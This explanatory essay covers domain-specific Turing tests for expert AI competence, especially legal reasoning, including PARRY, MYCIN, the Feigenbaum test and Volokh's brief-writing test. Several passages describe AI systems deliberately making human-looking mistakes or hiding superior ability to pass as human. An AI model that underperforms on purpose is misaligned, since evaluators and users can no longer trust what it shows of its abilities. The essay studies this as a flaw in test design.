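# The Turing test as a test of expert competence in AI, with legal reasoning as the main case

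## What is the imitation game, and what changes when it is played about one field?

A domain-specific Turing test is a blind comparison of an AI system's answers with a human specialist's in a single field. In a legal version, lawyers read two replies to the same question without knowing which came from a colleague and which from a program. They either guess who wrote each reply or say which is better. Researchers run these tests to find out whether an AI system can do skilled work to a professional standard. Law professors, doctors and scientists have taken part.

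The single-field test is based on the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Turing's game had no fixed subject, and limiting it to one field changes what a result means.

### Turing's game

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but gave it up within a page. He argued that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would require an opinion poll, which he thought absurd, so he replaced the question with a party game.

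In the imitation game, an inquirer (Turing's word was "interrogator") questions a man and a woman who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to make the inquirer answer wrongly. The woman tries to help the inquirer, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Both type their answers so that their voices don't reveal who they are. Turing then asked whether the inquirer would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version most people now know, the inquirer converses with a computer and a person and has to say which is the computer.

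Typed answers also kept physical traits out of the contest. Turing wanted a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities, and he saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh. He wrote that questions and answers suited almost any field of human endeavour, and his samples include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess problem. *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum, describes a later BBC radio discussion, from 1952, in which Turing said that the inquirer could ask "anything", and that the questions need not really be questions, "any more than questions in a law court are really questions".

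The significance of a good performance is less settled. Turing declined to define thinking, and he treated success in the game as sufficient for it but not necessary, since a thinking machine might play badly. Scholars still disagree about why he replaced the question of whether machines can think with one about the game, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives three readings. On a behaviourist reading, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. On an inductive reading, success is evidence that the machine imitates, or perhaps duplicates, whatever matters in a thinking brain. On a "response-dependence" reading, a machine thinks if people who play the game react to it as a thinker. The inductive reading applies most easily to specialists, because a client can treat a good result in a blind test as evidence of competence and revise that judgment in light of other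 evidence.

Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average inquirer would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Language models have now gone well beyond that. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 games in which an inquirer chatted with a person and an AI system simultaneously for five minutes, then judged which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, inquirers picked it as the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. Without the persona, they picked it 36% of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same persona, was picked 56% of the time, roughly level with its human opponents, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23%. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 19 May 2026. The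 newer GPT-5 also passed a version of the test, according to *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026).

Inquirers probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the games, and a player's lack of knowledge was among the most accurate signs that the player was human. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the work, Bergen explains that the models succeeded by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Passing it therefore does not show whether a system knows any law. The account also reports that undergraduates at the university did slightly better at the game than online participants, possibly because they could draw on shared knowledge of campus life to question one another.

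### One field instead of all of them

Turing tried a version of the game restricted to chess. In 1948 he described an idealised form of that experiment, in which someone plays against both a program and a person and "may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing" (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). In 2003 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed a version in which elite scientists try to tell a computer from an elite colleague.

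When the game is limited to one field, the inquirer sets a problem that a professional might meet at work, such as a tenant's dispute or a patient's symptoms, instead of making small talk. The evaluator, who assesses the answers, then needs knowledge of the field that Turing's average inquirer didn't need.

The first Loebner Prize competition, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991, shows what can happen when the inquirers lack that knowledge. The organisers limited each conversation to a single topic, chosen by the program's entrant or the human player. They recruited ten inquirers, who also gave the verdicts, through a newspaper advertisement. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) reports that three of the ten mistook Cynthia Clay, a human player who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much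 about Shakespeare. A Shakespeare scholar would be unlikely to draw that inference. Laypeople may also make the opposite error and mistake a confident, shallow answer for a deep one.

The conclusion changes too. A legal version tests the claim that the system can do a certain part of a lawyer's job about as well as a certain kind of lawyer, and it need not settle anything about thought. This claim is smaller than Turing's and more useful to a client or a law firm, but it depends on details that Turing could ignore, such as whether the questions resemble the work and how good the human specialist was.

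Some critics hold that a game with a fixed topic is no longer Turing's test. Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who served as a referee in Boston, reconstructed Turing's reasoning as a syllogism: humans show by their conversation that they are intelligent, so anything whose conversation passes for human must be intelligent too. This inference requires conversation that can turn to any topic. On Shieber's account, Turing chose natural language because it is open-ended, and a machine that passes for human only when discussing dry martinis (one of the topics in 1991) does not support the conclusion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also lists open-domain conversation as a key feature of the test, and contrasts it with tests of expert systems, such as programs that diagnose illness from laboratory results.

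Shieber also doubted that anyone could enforce a limit on topic. When the organisers and referees discussed what an inquirer might ask about the city of Washington, one referee wanted to rule out a question about marmosets in its zoo. Legal topics are just as hard to delimit, since a tenancy dispute can depend on how a boiler works. The Boston rules also restricted the manner of questioning by forbidding "trickery or guile", which ruled out typing gibberish or repeating a question to expose a program. Shieber quoted an earlier warning from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who himself headed the prize committee, that tacit limits on questioning often lead to "drastic overestimation of the powers of actually existing computer systems".

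Shieber thought part of the problem was that the organisers had limited the domain but not the task. Withdrawing money from an account, for example, is a task within the domain of finance. A free conversation about finance keeps most of the difficulties of free conversation on any subject. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) divided their comparisons by task and ran 72,191 tests across six tasks, including image captioning and word association. A legal test can limit both domain and task, for instance by asking for a short written opinion on a tenancy problem.

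The objection is sound if the test is meant to show thought, since a pass on tenancy law alone lends no support to Turing's conclusion. It has much less force if the test is meant to show competence, because a client does not need a lawyer who can also discuss sonnets. The client does need a lawyer whose understanding holds up under follow-up questions, and Turing described a way to test for that. He noted that examiners already play the game without the second player, under the name of *viva voce*, to discover whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". His imagined examiner stays with one sonnet and asks whether its comparison with a summer's day would work as well with a spring day or a winter's day. A specialist test that allows the same free questioning on a narrow subject keeps a good part of what Shieber thought lost, whereas one in which evaluators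 compare two finished documents keeps much less.

### Identification, preference and correctness

To "pass" can mean succeeding at any of three different tests. In an identification test, evaluators say which answer came from the machine. In a preference test, they say which answer is better, without being asked who wrote it. In a correctness check, someone compares the answer with facts, legal authorities or outcomes, rather than relying on evaluators' impressions.

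An example in Turing's own paper shows how an answer can help a machine pass as human but fail a test of correctness. One of his sample questions asks the hidden player to add 34957 to 70764. The player pauses for about thirty seconds and replies 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Whether or not Turing intended the error, he explains later that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because "deadly accuracy" would unmask it.

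A hypothetical legal question can distinguish all three outcomes. Suppose a state requires monthly tenants to give thirty days' notice "in writing" or owe the next month's rent, and its highest court ruled last year that an email does not count as writing. A tenant emails her notice on 1 March, leaves on 31 March, and asks whether she owes rent for April. She does, because her email was not valid notice.

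Suppose there are three replies. One program writes a polished page arguing that she owes nothing because an email serves the purpose of notice as well as a letter does. It reads like the work of an experienced lawyer, but it misses last year's ruling. Another program cites the ruling, answers correctly and suggests asking the landlord to waive the rent, but it uses the stock headings that evaluators associate with chatbots. A busy lawyer writes, "Yes, she owes it. Email isn't writing here."

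| Reply | Would evaluators take it for a lawyer's? | Would they prefer it? | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graceful page that misses the ruling | Probably | Yes, if they do not know the ruling | No |
| Chatbot-style memo that cites the ruling | No | Probably, if they know the ruling | Yes |
| The lawyer's two sentences | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

Preference depends more than any other outcome on who evaluates. Evaluators who don't know about a relevant ruling from last year would be comparing how well the answers are written, while those who know about it would reject a well-written answer that misses it, so their preferences would closely match correctness.

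Identification tests are also limited because a machine can fail one by giving answers that are plainly better than any colleague's, as the sum illustrates. The same answers would win every comparison in a preference test. So neither failing nor passing as human is necessarily evidence of how competent a system is. How many wins should count as a pass is a separate statistical question.

### Why lawyers might want a blind comparison

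Correctness is the obvious thing to measure in the tenant's case, but much legal work has no such definite answer to check against. Legal reasoning, roughly, means applying rules and earlier court decisions, called precedents, to a particular set of facts. Many of the rules come from statutes. Courts generally follow a precedent when a new case is similar enough to the old one. A lawyer works out which facts matter, finds the rules and precedents that bear on them, and argues for a result.

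The hard part is often deciding whether an earlier case is "sufficiently like" the present one. If last year's ruling on email did not exist, a lawyer might have to work from two older decisions, one that accepted a telegram as writing and one that rejected a voicemail. An email is like the telegram because it consists of words on a page or screen, but it is also like the voicemail because it may sit unopened in an electronic inbox. Two competent lawyers could therefore advise the tenant differently without either making a mistake.

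An answer key is of little use for a question like that, but lawyers can still tell a well-argued opinion from a poor one, as they do when they mark exams or review a junior colleague's draft. A blind comparison uses that skill without requiring a single right answer. Hiding the authorship prevents a famous name or a dislike of machines from influencing the verdict. In 1952, Turing imagined a jury in place of the lone inquirer, and thought that jurors afraid of being fooled might declare every hidden player a machine "without proper consideration". Asking evaluators only which opinion is better removes that temptation, because they never have to identify the machine.

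Even an open question has parts with definite answers. An evaluator can look up whether the telegram case exists and whether a later court overruled it, but may not do so when both opinions are persuasive.

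## How were machines first tested against specialists?

In the 1970s, specialists assessed programs blind in two experiments at Stanford University. In one, psychiatrists tried to tell a simulated patient from real ones. In the other, infectious-disease specialists rated treatment advice without knowing that some of it came from a program.

### PARRY, the simulated patient

PARRY was a program that imitated a paranoid patient in a typed interview. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues built it to model a theory of paranoia in which the patient tries to ward off humiliation. The program classified each message from the interviewer as malevolent (such as "You belong in a hospital"), benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a variable for anger, a threat raised one for fear, and the two together raised a third for mistrust. PARRY then picked a reply from prewritten lists, based on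 those three values and what had come up so far.

*A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) describes the interviews on which most of the later tests relied. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a patient from a locked ward by teletype, and rated every reply for paranoia on a scale from 0 to 9. They did not know that a simulation was involved. Colby's group had found that interviewers who know about a program ask questions meant to expose it instead of the questions a psychiatrist would ask. Colby sat with the patients and typed for those who couldn't, and a colleague corrected the interviewers' spelling before PARRY received their messages.

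PARRY's failures to understand could look like symptoms, which helped it. One psychiatrist asked whether the patient had been trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that the reply did not follow, but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly.

The psychiatrists who made these first ratings, and 33 others who read transcripts, made 41 comparisons between PARRY and a patient. They rated the patient more paranoid in 20, PARRY more paranoid in 15, and the two equal in six. Colby and colleagues took this as support for the simulation. The near balance is less impressive than it looks because the total combines two versions of the program. A strong version, with delusions about the Mafia, was rated more paranoid than the patient in 11 of 17 comparisons, while a milder version was rated less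 paranoid in 18 of 24.

Colby and Hilf next ran an identification test, reported in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (1972). They mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists, told them that one "patient" was a computer model, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Because psychiatrists might know patients but not computers, Colby and Hilf repeated the test with 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right. Both groups did about as well as chance, although with so few replies the psychiatrists' true rate could plausibly have been as high as 66.5%. The judges could not ask their own questions, and Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY, the model, would fail if people who knew both psychiatry and computing could conduct the interviews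 themselves.

The most damaging evidence against the identification test came from the same laboratory. In *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, Colby and Hilf (1973) tested a version of PARRY that gave its stock replies at random, whatever the interviewer typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and 69 others compared the transcripts with a real patient's. Only 34 of the 69, or 49%, identified the program, so the random version did as well as the one that embodied the theory.

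Ratings of separate traits distinguished PARRY from patients more clearly. Colby and Hilf sent transcripts to another 400 psychiatrists and asked them about twelve traits. Those who replied rated PARRY significantly differently from the patients on seven. For example, they rated PARRY as worse at understanding language, angrier and less delusional. The random version did even worse on some traits. *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1974) reports that it averaged 5.94 on a 0–9 scale of thought disorder, while PARRY averaged 3.78 and patients 2.99. By then, Colby had concluded that asking which player is the machine is not a stringent test, because over a teletype "almost anything is accepted as being human".

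PARRY is also an odd precedent for tests of professional skill. The survey *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022) treats it as a possible edge case because it was compared with paranoid patients, not rational people. The specialists served only as evaluators, and PARRY imitated a patient's behaviour, which nobody would call correct or incorrect. Its irrelevant replies could be attributed to illness, but a client would not excuse a lawyer's irrelevant replies that way.

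### MYCIN and the meningitis cases

MYCIN, another Stanford program, recommended antimicrobial drugs for serious infections. Meningitis was difficult for both the program and doctors because treatment often has to begin before the laboratory has identified the organism. The prescriber has to cover the likely causes without using too many drugs, and specialists disagree about how to do this. MYCIN had done well in an earlier evaluation on blood infections, but the results were hard to interpret because the study was not blind and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment.

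In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) hid who had written each prescription. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked selected ten difficult cases from hospital records, covering bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student all received a written summary of each case. The human prescribers could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription.

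The evaluators were eight specialists from other institutions who had all published on managing meningitis. They saw the ten prescriptions for each case in random order and in a uniform format, and did not know that one prescriber was a program. Before rating anything, they wrote down what they would have prescribed. Then they classed each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable, and the first two classes counted as acceptable.

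| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) acceptable to a majority of evaluators | Cases (of 10) in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

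MYCIN had the highest rating of the ten prescribers, but it led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases. That is too little evidence to conclude that it was better than the specialists, but it is reasonable to conclude that it prescribed about as well as they did on these cases. The student and the resident scored well below the faculty average, which means that the evaluators' ratings reflected differences in training. PARRY's identification test, by contrast, had not even separated a program that responded to questions from one that ignored them.

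The last column is a correctness check, which Yu and colleagues could make because laboratories had eventually identified the organisms. The check alone would have been misleading, because a prescriber can always cover more organisms by prescribing more drugs. The hospital doctors who treated the patients never missed a treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. The evaluators could mark down this overprescribing, and the check could identify a plausible prescription that would not have worked.

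The top score was only 65 per cent partly because the evaluators disagreed with one another, so no prescription could satisfy all of them. In one case MYCIN recommended penicillin alone. Four evaluators had chosen the same treatment, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's advice unacceptable. The same panel rated the human prescribers, so it makes sense to compare MYCIN's score with theirs. Yu and colleagues thought the method would suit other decisions with no clear right or wrong choice, and many legal questions fit that description.

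### The Feigenbaum test

Programs such as MYCIN were known as expert systems, Edward Feigenbaum's term for programs that rival the best human specialists in a narrow area. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), Feigenbaum observed that none of them would pass Turing's test, although some were world-class at their own task. The test requires the inquirer to combine every aspect of intelligence into one judgment of whether the respondent is human, so a machine that devised physical theories as well as Einstein but handled ordinary language badly would fail.

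Feigenbaum thought Turing's test mostly examined breadth, the range of everyday life a person can talk about. A computer would need a huge store of common sense to pass, and building one was a distant prospect in 2003. He proposed testing depth of reasoning instead, the quality "which distinguishes the Einstein from you and me".

The organisers first choose three fields from natural science, engineering or medicine. Feigenbaum's example was astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology, and he was willing to include up to ten fields. In each field, the expert participant must belong to the US National Academies, whose members are among the country's leading scientists, engineers and doctors. The evaluator is another member from the same field, and also asks the questions, as in Turing's game. For example, an astrophysicist would question a fellow astrophysicist and a computer without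 knowing which was which.

The evaluator can set problems and ask for explanations or theories, as they might with a colleague. An astrophysicist could describe an unexplained dip in a star's brightness, ask both players what might have caused it, and then ask what observation would prove them wrong. PARRY's evaluators had only transcripts, so they could not ask follow-up questions.

Feigenbaum suggested that the organisers could hold the conversation entirely in the "heavily jargonized and stylized language" that specialists use among themselves, so that the test would not also examine a computer's command of ordinary English. This makes the test fairer to a machine that reasons well but writes poorly. However, it assumes that people who know the jargon can also do the work, which is not always true.

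At the end, the evaluator says which player is the colleague. The organisers can repeat the game with other pairs from the same field. The computer succeeds if the evaluator cannot reliably identify the colleague in one of the three fields. Feigenbaum modelled this standard on the computer scientist Jim Gray's goal of winning Turing's game 30% of the time. However, succeeding in one field out of three is different from winning 30% of games, and it is a statistically weak standard if there are few rounds.

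Matching Academy members is a very high bar, and Feigenbaum said that matching a student at the end of a college major, a master's degree or a doctorate would each mark significant progress. He also proposed an extended version of the test for a computer that keeps up with its field by reading new publications. The computer would take the test twice over four years and would have to pass once. Legal knowledge also goes out of date, as in the example of the tenant who relied on an email, so a single pass would not be good evidence of a legal AI system's competence for long.

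### Knowledge before cleverness

The Feigenbaum test is a test of reasoning, but Feigenbaum thought passing it would depend mainly on extensive knowledge of the field, and much less on elegant methods of reasoning. Decades of building expert systems had persuaded him of this. The knowledge he had in mind included facts, concepts, remembered cases, analogies and rules of thumb for "good guessing".

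He illustrated this with the view from his window at Stanford, with the mathematics department on one side and the medical school on the other. The mathematicians were among the most powerful reasoners in the world, but in a medical emergency he would want his colleagues to rush him to the doctors, who would need only fairly simple reasoning to apply what they knew.

MYCIN's results fit this view. Yu and colleagues attributed much of its success to a knowledge base on meningitis that was more detailed than most physicians' knowledge and more current than any textbook. In one of the ten cases, the recommended drug combination had appeared only in recent specialist journals. Yu's group also credited the program's thoroughness, which is a matter of method as well as knowledge, because it always checked for rare diseases.

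The window example proves less than Feigenbaum wanted. It shows that reasoning without medical knowledge is useless in an emergency room, which few people would dispute, but not that reasoning makes little difference between two doctors who know the same medicine. His test is closer to the second case, because both people in it have spent a career in the field. If they share most of their knowledge, the better one may well be better because of how they reason with it.

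Feigenbaum's case for the test also contains some tension. He called depth the more manageable target because computer scientists were better at reasoning processes than at building knowledge bases, yet he expected an excellent performance to come largely from knowledge. Both claims can hold if a single field requires far less knowledge than everyday conversation. He still regarded building that knowledge base as the bottleneck, and he proposed a separate challenge in which humans would encode a beginner's understanding of the subject by hand and a computer would then acquire most of the knowledge by reading. Today's language models also learn by reading, but they don't start from hand-encoded knowledge.

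### The machine that is too good

Feigenbaum saw that his test would stop working for a machine that surpassed the best scientists. He borrowed the idea of such an "ultraintelligent" computer from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the Second World War. The machine would be easy to tell from an elite scientist because it would offer solutions and theories that no human had yet reached. These would be plausible, stand up to questioning, and prove either correct or interesting enough to test by experiment.

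A machine that was noticeably better than the human specialist would fail Feigenbaum's test, just as a machine that is too accurate at sums would fail Turing's. The score alone would not distinguish it from an incompetent program. The evaluator's reasons might, but Feigenbaum's rule for success doesn't use them. *Learning to Play* (2026) makes a related complaint that Turing's original test gives a computer a reason to hold back so that it does not seem inhumanly smart. The incentive is odder in Feigenbaum's version, where a machine with a new theory in astrophysics would do better to hide it from an astrophysicist evaluator.

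### Accepting or rejecting the work

In *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI* (2022), Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues at NEC Laboratories Europe, a corporate research centre, built on Feigenbaum's idea but removed the guessing. They wanted a common way to assess AI systems that explain their answers. They proposed a framework but ran no experiment.

A leading expert in the field sends out tasks. A random draw assigns each task either to another human expert or to an AI system. The lead expert does not know who solved it, or even that there are different solvers, and accepts or rejects the solution according to written guidelines. The result is a pair of acceptance rates:

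- *p*<sub>S</sub> = the number of the AI system's solutions that the lead expert accepts, divided by the number of tasks assigned to the system
- *p*<sub>E</sub> = the same fraction for the human expert

If the lead expert accepts 45 of the system's 50 solutions and 40 of the human expert's 50, the acceptance rates are 90% and 80%. Saralajew and colleagues would compare the two rates without giving the system a pass or fail. They would say that the system does worse than the human expert if its rate is much lower, behaves like the human expert if the rates are about equal, and shows superhuman ability if its rate is much higher.

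Not telling the lead expert that an AI system is taking part removes the perverse incentive in Feigenbaum's game. Nobody is trying to identify a machine, so imitating human limitations does not help a machine's score, while a better solution can raise it. Saralajew and colleagues also withheld this information because people who know that an AI system is taking part may be biased against it.

The lead expert must be able to check the solutions, however long that takes, but does not have to be able to solve the tasks. Saralajew and colleagues gave the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers could confirm its predictions by experiment without predicting the shapes themselves. Feigenbaum's ultraintelligent computer could get credit in the same way if somebody could test its theories.

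The MYCIN evaluation had already used much of this design. It compared the program with human prescribers, and its evaluators did not know that a program was involved. Yu and colleagues gave every case to every prescriber, whereas in the newer design each task goes to one solver. Separate tasks make it easier to hide the comparison, but the assessment then needs enough of them for the easy and hard ones to even out. MYCIN's evaluators compared each prescription with their own preference, so half of them could reject what the other half would have prescribed. Saralajew and colleagues instead wanted guidelines to specify as precisely as possible what counts as acceptable, because the lead expert will fill any gap with personal taste. They suggested mixing in tasks with known solutions to check that the lead expert was following the guidelines, since one who carelessly accepted everything would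 make any two solvers look equal.

Acceptance can differ from correctness, because a lead expert may reject a correct answer whose explanation does not meet the guidelines, or accept a wrong one if the guidelines are loose. Saralajew and colleagues worked out a special case in which the two coincide. The task is to classify items, and the lead expert accepts an answer only if it matches the human expert's label. The system's acceptance rate is then its ordinary accuracy, but the human's rate is 100% by definition, so no system can beat it. A superhuman result is possible only if the lead expert sometimes rejects the human's work and can recognise something better. Even then, a brilliant solution counts the same as an adequate one, because each is a single acceptance.

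## How would a Turing test for legal reasoning work?

Two proposals describe in some detail how to test an AI system as a lawyer. In 2020, Lance Eliot, an AI scientist and a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, proposed an identification test in which experts question a lawyer and a program. In 2019, Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, proposed a preference test in which a blind panel compares written work, and argued that governments could eventually use it to choose court judges. Neither ran an experiment. AI legal analysis was still primitive at the time, and Volokh acknowledged that programs might never write a persuasive legal argument of any complexity.

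### Eliot's nine elements

Eliot (2020) pointed out in *Turing Test and the Practice of Law* that there is no accepted way to check whether legal software is autonomous. Companies that sell such software can therefore call it autonomous with little risk of being contradicted. Eliot divided Turing's game into nine elements that the organisers of a legal version would need to settle.

Four of them are the inquirers, the human participant, the AI legal reasoner and the observers. Eliot thought a legal test might need several inquirers, since one person can hardly know all of the law. He also worried that the inquirers' choice of questions might sway their judgement, since they act as prosecutor, judge and jury at once. The human participant is a lawyer with whom the program is compared. The lawyer has to make a sincere effort and would probably need a computer, but could not use the AI system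 under test, because the comparison would then make little sense. The AI legal reasoner can work in any way its developers choose, and may hide its abilities by making human-looking mistakes. Observers, whom Turing did not discuss, would help outsiders to trust the result.

The test has no standard set of questions. Eliot expected a good inquirer to invent new ones in response to the answers, which can take any form. Turing set so few rules that an inquirer could in theory ask one player a single question, ignore the other and announce a verdict. Eliot wanted explicit rules to prevent this, and he considered five minutes too short for a proper inquiry.

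The remaining elements are the conclusion, which is the inquirer's verdict, and the reverse Turing test, a term with more than one meaning. In one version, the inquirer looks for the human instead of the machine, which Eliot thought made little difference. In another, the human participant pretends to be the machine, as software developers sometimes do to find out what users want from a program. Eliot included the reverse test for completeness and did not assess its value.

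### Seven levels of autonomy

Eliot set the nine elements against seven levels of autonomy in a grid, so that a more ambitious claim about a system requires a harder test. At Level 0, lawyers work on paper. Level 1 covers everyday tools such as word processors, and Level 2 covers more advanced aids, such as software that predicts how a case will end. Eliot considered the test applicable only from Level 3 upwards, because any software below that level only assists a lawyer.

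| Level | What the system can do | Inquirer and human participant | Questions | Eliot's name for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Semi-autonomous | Some legal reasoning, without full autonomy | Preferably an expert inquirer; an expert participant | Minimal depth | "Notable" |
| 4. Domain autonomous | Work alone in one area of law | Experts in that area | That area only | Domain-only pass |
| 5. Fully autonomous | Work alone in every area of law | Several experts in each role | All areas | Full pass |
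| 6. Superhuman | Exceed human legal reasoning | The world's leading experts | All areas and beyond | Exemplary pass |

Eliot did not expect a Level 3 system to pass. The test would show the system's developers how much it could do alone and what it still lacked. Because the questions and rules are undemanding, an unexpected pass would justify more development and a harder test, but not letting the system work unsupervised.

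A pass at Level 4 supports a claim about only one area of law. A system that passes with tenancy specialists as inquirer and human participant has not shown that it can reason about tax law. Eliot took the idea of a limited domain from self-driving cars, which may be able to drive themselves only in certain conditions. At Level 5, the claim is that the system can handle any legal question as well as human experts can, so the inquirers would have to test it on every area of law. Eliot thought any untested area would leave the conclusion in doubt.

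The test is least workable at Level 6. Eliot saw that the people devising it would be less capable than the system they were testing, and he suggested using legal questions that human lawyers have been unable to answer. But a player that answers such a question reveals that it is the machine. Feigenbaum noticed this problem in his own test, and Eliot's grid doesn't solve it.

Even a full pass would not authorise a system to practise law. Eliot wanted to know when AI might be ready to practise without a lawyer's supervision, but he left open what should happen if a system reached Level 4, 5 or 6. He called the grid a "strawman", meaning a first draft for others to revise, and suggested that numerical scores or weights might replace its verbal entries, but he gave no scoring rule. He also noted that an inquirer could identify the machine by tossing a coin and that one trial proves little, but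 he did not say how many would be enough.

His most serious doubt is that legal reasoning may depend so heavily on general intelligence that nobody can test it separately. Shieber raised a similar doubt about limiting a conversation to one topic. A system might fail a tenancy test because it misunderstands people, even if its legal reasoning is sound, and the inquirer's verdict would not distinguish this from a failure of legal reasoning. The grid is more useful for planning, because it requires anyone who claims that a system can practise law to specify how much law and to recruit experts who cover all of it.

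### The Modified John Henry Test

In an American folk song, a railway worker named John Henry, who hammers holes for explosives, races a steam drill, wins and dies of the effort. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, considered the victory practically pointless. The railway could not hire a whole team of John Henrys, so it needed only a drill that was more cost-effective than an average team. His Modified John Henry Test compares a program with average practitioners for the same reason:

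1. About ten average practitioners and the program each carry out about ten tasks.
2. If there is no objective way to measure the results, a panel of about ten experts assesses everyone's work without knowing which participant is the program.
3. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average practitioner.

Volokh called this baseline the "Ordinary Schlub Criterion" (a schlub is an unimpressive person). It is the average performance of the people the program would replace, so it can be high. A company with billions at stake in a deal would compare a translation program with the first-rate translators it normally hires, and a program proposed for the US Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges. The panel need not be unanimous. The organisers could accept a simple majority or, if they are more cautious, require a larger one.

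For lawyers, the task is to write briefs, the written arguments that each side submits to a court. Ten lawyers write ten briefs each, the program writes ten on the same issues, and ten retired judges say which briefs persuade them most. Producing and judging 110 briefs would be expensive, but one test could serve many clients. Volokh expected the developer to pay an impartial organisation to run the test, with a flat fee for the judges so that their pay did not depend on the result. Clients who still wanted a lawyer to edit the program's briefs could later test edited briefs against unedited ones, and stop paying for the editing if the panel found no difference.

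As in the framework of Saralajew and colleagues, a program gains nothing by hiding its strengths. But the panel cannot ask follow-up questions, as Eliot's inquirer could. A program that writes an excellent brief might be unable to defend it at a hearing. Volokh accepted this limit for the brief-writing program, and treated jobs such as interviewing witnesses as separate problems that would need different programs.

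### From persuasive briefs to persuasive rulings

Volokh's argument for persuasion as the criterion starts with the client, who pays for a brief to persuade a court. The client may also want it to be reasonable and wise, but in a brief those qualities matter only as far as they help to persuade. It makes no difference to the client whether the program "really" understands the precedents it cites.

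He then turned to the staff attorneys who draft rulings for judges. A ruling also has to persuade people, although it does not argue for a client. It should convince the parties, or at least show them that the court considered their arguments. On a court with several judges, the author often needs colleagues to join the opinion, and a trial judge may hope to persuade an appeal court to uphold the decision. Trial judges in Pennsylvania even write opinions that end by saying the appeal court should affirm their order. A program that writes persuasive briefs should therefore need only modest changes to draft persuasive rulings.

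A staff attorney may also recommend who should win. Volokh's program would do this by writing the best opinion it could for each possible result and choosing the result with the most persuasive opinion. In his notation, the program chooses the *r* in *R* for which *P(M(r))* is highest, where *R* is the set of possible results, *M(r)* is the most persuasive opinion for result *r*, and *P* measures how persuasive an opinion is to a particular audience. In the case of the tenant who gave notice by email, it would write one opinion that she owes April's rent and another that she does not, estimate how persuasive the panel would find each, and issue the more persuasive one.

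The most controversial step connects persuasion to correctness. Volokh thought asking a panel to identify the "correct" result would achieve little, because lawyers disagree about what makes a result correct, and a single lawyer may find several results defensible. Each evaluator can still say whether an opinion persuaded them to accept its result, which Volokh distinguished from admiring the craft of an argument that leaves the reader unconvinced. Evaluators who are persuaded in this sense believe the result is legally correct, whatever they take "correct" to mean.

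Volokh then extended the argument to appointing the program as a judge. Law firms review a junior lawyer's drafts one by one until they trust the lawyer's judgment, and then make the lawyer a partner. He saw no sensible way to call a program bad at judging if its opinions persuaded a panel at least as often as human judges' opinions did.

### Persuaded but wrong

Volokh defined persuasion as bringing the evaluator to agree, so a persuaded panel thinks the result correct, but the panel may still be wrong. Volokh answers that no truly objective measure exists for most legal questions, so the best anyone can do is choose trustworthy evaluators and see who persuades them. Presidents and senators already choose human judges partly by reading their past opinions and deciding whether they agree with them.

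This answer works well when the law is unsettled. If the only precedents on the tenant's email were the telegram and voicemail cases, the considered agreement of ten retired judges would be good evidence that an opinion was sound. But evaluators who do not know of last year's ruling may sincerely accept a mistaken opinion.

The test offers some protection against that mistake, because the panel also reads opinions on the same case by human participants, one of whom may cite the ruling. When a program works alone as a judge, there are no other opinions to compare with its own. The landlord's lawyer is then most likely to point out last year's ruling, but Volokh suggested that AI judges might make brief-writers unnecessary, since the judge program could find the law and the arguments itself. He did see some reasons to keep briefs, among them that a differently designed program might notice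 something the judge program had missed.

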